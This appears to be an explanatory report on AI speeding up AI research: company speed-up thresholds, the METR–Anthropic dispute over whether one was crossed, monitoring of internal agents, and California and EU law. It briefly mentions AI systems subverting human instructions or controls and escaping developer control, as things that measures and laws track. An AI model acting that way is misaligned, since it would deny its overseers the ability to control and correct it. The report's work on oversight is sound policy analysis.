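None of these studies measures a progress multiplier for a field outside AI. Paper counts measure output, and the other studies each cover one tool, a few drugs or one set of tasks. To estimate a multiplier, researchers would have to track an outcome that a technology's users care about, such as the number of effective new drugs, and separate AI's contribution from the effects of money, staff and other new tools.

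The paper counts allow a rough guess at how much AI could have sped up technology by mid-2024. If half of all scientists used AI, each did 36 to 60% more research as a result, and the extra papers were as valuable as the old ones, world research effort would rise by 18 to 30%. With λ at 0.75, technology would progress about 1.13 to 1.22 times as fast. That is probably too high for the AI of that time, since much of the gain seems to have been in writing and some of the extra papers were weak. Today's AI could do more, but doubling the pace would take an immediate 2.5-fold rise in research effort.

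AlphaFold made one task at least thousands of times faster, yet by the rough calculation above it increased research on proteins by at most about 14% on average. That is a substantial effect for a single tool, and it was still growing in 2024. The gap between the speedup and the increase in research supports Benjamin Jones's argument that the range of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does any one of them.

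The effects on patients will take longer to appear. The drug company Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, about seven years before the expected decision on its approval. On the same schedule, a drug that AI designs in 2026 would reach an approval decision in 2033. Even if AI has doubled the number of good drug candidates this year, the number of approved drugs could not rise as a result until the 2030s.

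## Speed-up thresholds in company policies and law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety policy that lists abilities an AI system might acquire and the precautions the company would take in response. All three policies cover AI that speeds up AI research. Their thresholds are far lower than a century of progress in a decade, and Anthropic has reportedly crossed its own threshold.

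### The wording of the thresholds

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes Anthropic's threshold as the point at which the company's AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of AI progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy defined the threshold in terms of effective compute, which Anthropic estimated had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Two years of growth at that rate within a single year would be roughly a thousandfold increase (35 × 35). The increase counted whether Anthropic observed or only projected it, and it had to occur in the world's most capable model, whoever built it.

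OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches *High* if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches *Critical* if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be an AI research scientist better than any human. The other would be an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time equal progress took in 2024. The faster time might be four weeks, for example, and the pace would have to last several months.

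OpenAI gives no speed-up factor for its High level, but the equation for new ideas gives a rough estimate. If each assistant does as much as the researcher it helps, research effort doubles, and with λ at 0.75 progress is about 1.7 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the assistants had to wait for the same chips. OpenAI could therefore reach High somewhat before the speed of progress doubles, and Critical well after.

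The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives no numerical threshold. Its first level is for AI that has helped speed up AI progress "substantially" from historical rates. Its second is for AI that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

| Threshold | Factor | Baseline | Duration | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 2018–2024 in the 2025 version | One year | Stronger security and internal monitoring |
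| OpenAI, High | None | 2024 | None | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5, or a superhuman AI researcher | 2024 | Several months for the factor | Development halts until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | None | "Historical rates" | None | Stronger security and a safety review |
| Google DeepMind, automation | None | None | None | Still stronger security and a safety review |

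### Why the factors are so low

A century of progress in a decade is ninety years more than usual. Anthropic's threshold requires only one extra year of progress, and OpenAI's fivefold pace also adds one year if it lasts three months. The companies set their thresholds this low because safeguards must be ready when the thresholds are reached, and safeguards take time to build.

Suppose a company needs eighteen months to secure its models against theft by a foreign government. If progress runs at twice the usual pace, its models will improve in that time as much as they normally would in three years. At five times the pace, they will improve by seven and a half years' worth. If the company waited to start until there were signs that society had changed, it would be protecting much more dangerous models than it had planned for.

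OpenAI gave a similar reason in the first version of its framework, in 2023, warning that a burst of improvement "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Tom Davidson, who studies such bursts at Forethought, told Transformer that going slowly matters most when the most extreme risks are emerging. His argument supports a limit on the pace itself as well as a deadline for safeguards. Of the levels in the table, only OpenAI's Critical comes close to a limit on pace, because it requires a halt.

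Feedback is another reason to set a low threshold. In the model with three elasticities, a loop of strength 0.5 makes long-run progress twice as fast, a loop of strength 0.8 makes it five times as fast, and self-sustaining acceleration begins at 1. Going from two to five times as fast therefore takes a smaller increase in strength than going from one to two. If the loop strengthens at a steady rate, a company that starts preparing when progress is five times as fast has less than half as long before self-sustaining acceleration as one that starts when it is twice as fast.

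### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

The disagreement began before anyone claimed that Anthropic had doubled its pace. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on the staff survey that METR wanted it to improve, and METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI research was fully automated.

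In August, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was still less than twofold, and its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 also treated the threshold as not yet reached. METR's main report in November put the pace at about twice that of 2024 and 2025. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. These two judgements are compatible because METR describes the threshold as an early warning.

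According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra read her METR colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

Part of the dispute concerned the small difference between two and 1.97, the figure METR derived from Anthropic's private report. A speed-up of 1.97 amounts to 23.6 months of progress in a year, about eleven days short of two years. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No one can measure AI progress to within eleven days, and such a small gap cannot determine whether a company's models need protection from spies.

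How sure a company must be matters more. If it must act once its best estimate of the speed-up reaches a factor of two, Anthropic could reasonably say in August that it had not reached the threshold. If it must act as soon as it cannot rule out a factor of two, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, because the private report called it plausible that the true factor was higher. The second rule is better suited to an early warning. But with estimates as wide as METR's range of 1.3 to 3, it could require a company to act when the true speed-up was only 1.3.

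Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish did not say in his reply to METR whether the company had crossed the threshold. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he promised that Anthropic would report within weeks on where it stood against its policy and would announce new safety and security measures.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. The company had not said what it would do as a result, only that it was evaluating the implications, although the policy was supposed to have settled much of that in advance.

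Some people still doubt that the pace of progress has doubled. Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for this jump, he estimates from the test scores that progress sped up by a factor of about 1.4, or 17 months of progress in a year. METR found that training compute had not grown faster than before over the whole period, but a single large run could still steepen a trend line that covers only a year.

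Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had let METR publish, and not METR's main reason for its conclusion. The reply is fair, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it. Karthik Tadepalli tried to test the result with public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

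### Two years of progress since when?

The choice of baseline could reverse the conclusion about whether Anthropic has met the threshold. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in METR's baseline period of 2024 and 2025, METR's estimate implies growth of about eightyfold a year now. The 2025 version of the policy set the threshold at thousandfold growth in a year, which would take three times the 2024–2025 rate of progress. By that calculation, Anthropic would be well short.

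Benchmark scores can support the opposite conclusion, because several measures of AI ability rose faster after 2024 than before. If progress in METR's baseline period was already 1.5 times as fast as between 2018 and 2024, a further speed-up of 1.33 times would double the 2018–2024 rate. METR's best estimate of the speed-up is well above 1.33. A threshold therefore has to specify the measure of progress as well as the dates.

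A threshold also has to specify whose progress counts. The 2025 wording referred to the world's most capable model, so a company that was only catching up with its rivals could not have triggered it. METR's estimate is 1.9 for Anthropic alone but 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. A threshold for the whole field is a better guide to how dangerous the best AI may become, but a company can measure its own progress far more easily, and it has to protect its own models whether or not they are the best in the world.

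### How much of the speed-up must come from AI?

A company can also speed up its progress by hiring more people or buying better data. If METR's best guess about AI's share is right, other causes brought Anthropic's progress to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. Anthropic therefore meets a twofold threshold if every cause counts, but not if only AI does. With the same contribution from other causes, the total speed-up would have to be about 2.4 for AI alone to double the pace.

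The version that counts total progress is useful for safeguards, which have to keep up with progress whatever causes it. Only the version that counts AI's share shows how strong the feedback is, and therefore whether progress is likely to keep accelerating. OpenAI's fivefold test times whole generations of models, so it measures the speed-up without identifying the cause. OpenAI would then have to judge whether the faster pace came from automated research or from something else.

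### When the tests run out

Companies have often tried to show that they are below a threshold by testing their models on research tasks. This stops working when models score close to the maximum, because a model slightly better than the test requires and one far better would get nearly the same score. In an earlier system card, Anthropic said all its tests of AI research ability were close to that point. It also reported a survey of heavy users of its AI, whose median estimate was that it doubled their working speed.

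METR's RE-Bench test compares AI agents with human experts on self-contained research problems. Transformer reported in 2025 that the best models beat the experts over the first two hours and then fell behind. Charles Foster of METR called the test an early warning sign, because it leaves out much of what real AI research requires, such as working with large, unfamiliar codebases. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

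Harder tests would help for a while, but they are expensive. To know how hard a month-long task is, a company must pay skilled people to spend a month on it, and models may have improved by the time they finish. Surveys are cheaper, but METR's trial with open-source programmers suggests that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

### An answer that comes too late

A threshold that requires a year of fast progress cannot give a prompt warning. Suppose a company's pace doubles overnight on 1 January. Its average pace over the past twelve months is only 1.5 times the old rate at the end of June, and does not reach twice the old rate until the end of December. If the pace instead rises steadily from one to three times the old rate during the year, the average also reaches twice the old rate at the end of December, but by then the company's current pace is three times the old rate.

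This problem is more serious for OpenAI's fivefold test. If a new generation of models arrives every four weeks and the company needs three months to confirm the pace, it will have built about three generations before the test is met. Those would be the models that the Critical level is supposed to hold back until safeguards exist.

Both companies have partial remedies. OpenAI's other sign of the Critical level, a superhuman AI researcher, could appear before any measured speed-up. Anthropic's 2025 wording allowed projections, and its later filing reportedly relied in part on what it expected from its next models. A projection can trigger the threshold in time, but it is easier to dispute than a measurement. A company that did not want to cross the threshold could assume that its progress was about to slow, and outsiders would have little evidence to the contrary.

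### Who decides

Anthropic wrote its threshold, chose how to measure it, judged whether it had been reached and decided which evidence the public could see. It also involved METR, which it was not required to do, and METR was free to disagree publicly. But METR could not publish most of the evidence that had persuaded it, and Anthropic alone decides what happens next.

Companies have incentives both for and against concluding that they have crossed a threshold. Crossing one can mean expensive security work, slower research and unwelcome attention from governments, but it can also help a company that is about to sell shares attract investors. McCandlish presents the METR project as an example of why outside evaluators are useful, and notes that Anthropic has separately committed to embedding such evaluators in the company, according to ETV Bharat. Outside evaluators could make the judgement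 less dependent on the company, especially if they could publish their reasons and did not need an invitation each time.

### Indicators besides the speed-up

Because the speed-up is hard to measure, researchers and companies have proposed other quantities to track. In March 2026, Alan Chan and colleagues published *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes measures for companies and outside organisations. These include the share of research spending that goes on computing and other capital instead of people, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert human instructions or controls. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether AI speeds up safety research as much as research on new abilities, and whether people can still oversee the work.

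The spending measure would help show how strongly AI's ability feeds back into research, which is one of the least certain numbers in the debate over self-sustaining acceleration. Companies already have the figure in their accounts, and it doesn't depend on how productive anyone feels. But it can mislead, because it also rises when chips become more expensive or a company starts one very large experiment.

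Anthropic's index of automated research comes closest to regular reporting of this kind. It rates each area of work from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI does everything by itself. In August, Claude led 26% of the work. That share was rated AL4, meaning Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area.

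Anthropic also published figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to human reviewers. With ten times as many agents behaving the same way, reviewers would have to examine about 500 a week. A company could base a threshold on that workload, for example by adding agents only while reviewers can examine every urgent case within a day.

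The safety share of computing power is harder to interpret. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the part used by AI doing research. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and notes that some safety work depends more on people than on chips. A constant share would also not guarantee that safety research keeps up with other AI research, because AI may speed up the two by different amounts.

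Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar measurements, but BusinessToday reports that it also warned that no standard method exists and that AI systems may be poor judges of work done by AI. Without a common method, a company could appear to have automated twice as much research as a rival only because it defined "leading a task" more loosely.

### What the law requires

California and the European Union have the two main sets of legal rules for developers of the most capable AI. Both regulate AI mostly by the computing power used in training and the harm a model could do. Neither includes a speed-up threshold, such as requiring a company to act once its research becomes two or five times as fast.

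California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and explain which thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. Internal use is relevant because AI speeds up AI research inside the company, often before the public can use the model. But the law defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage from particular causes, such as a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. A company that doubled its pace of progress would therefore not have to report the doubling itself.

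The same law prohibits a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its published framework, including its own speed-up threshold, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This would probably protect a company that honestly estimated its speed-up at 1.9 when others estimated 2.1, but not one that knew it had crossed its threshold and denied it.

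The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a *systemic risk*, one that could affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Such a threshold measures the size of a training run, so it can miss a speed-up in research. If better algorithms let a company reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, a model that would have exceeded the threshold could fall below it, although regulators can still designate individual models as a systemic risk.

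The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes closer. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the things developers should consider when looking for systemic risks. Signatories must define their own risk levels, say what they will do at each, and report to the EU's AI Office on the models they release. The code leaves the choice of speed-up factor, baseline and duration to them.

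If Rodriguez's account of the filing is right, the public learned from a document for investors that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. American securities law has no rule about the speed of AI research either, but it requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose information that would matter to a buyer. That requirement doesn't cover companies that stay private, and investors may care less than the general public about what happens if the safeguards are late.
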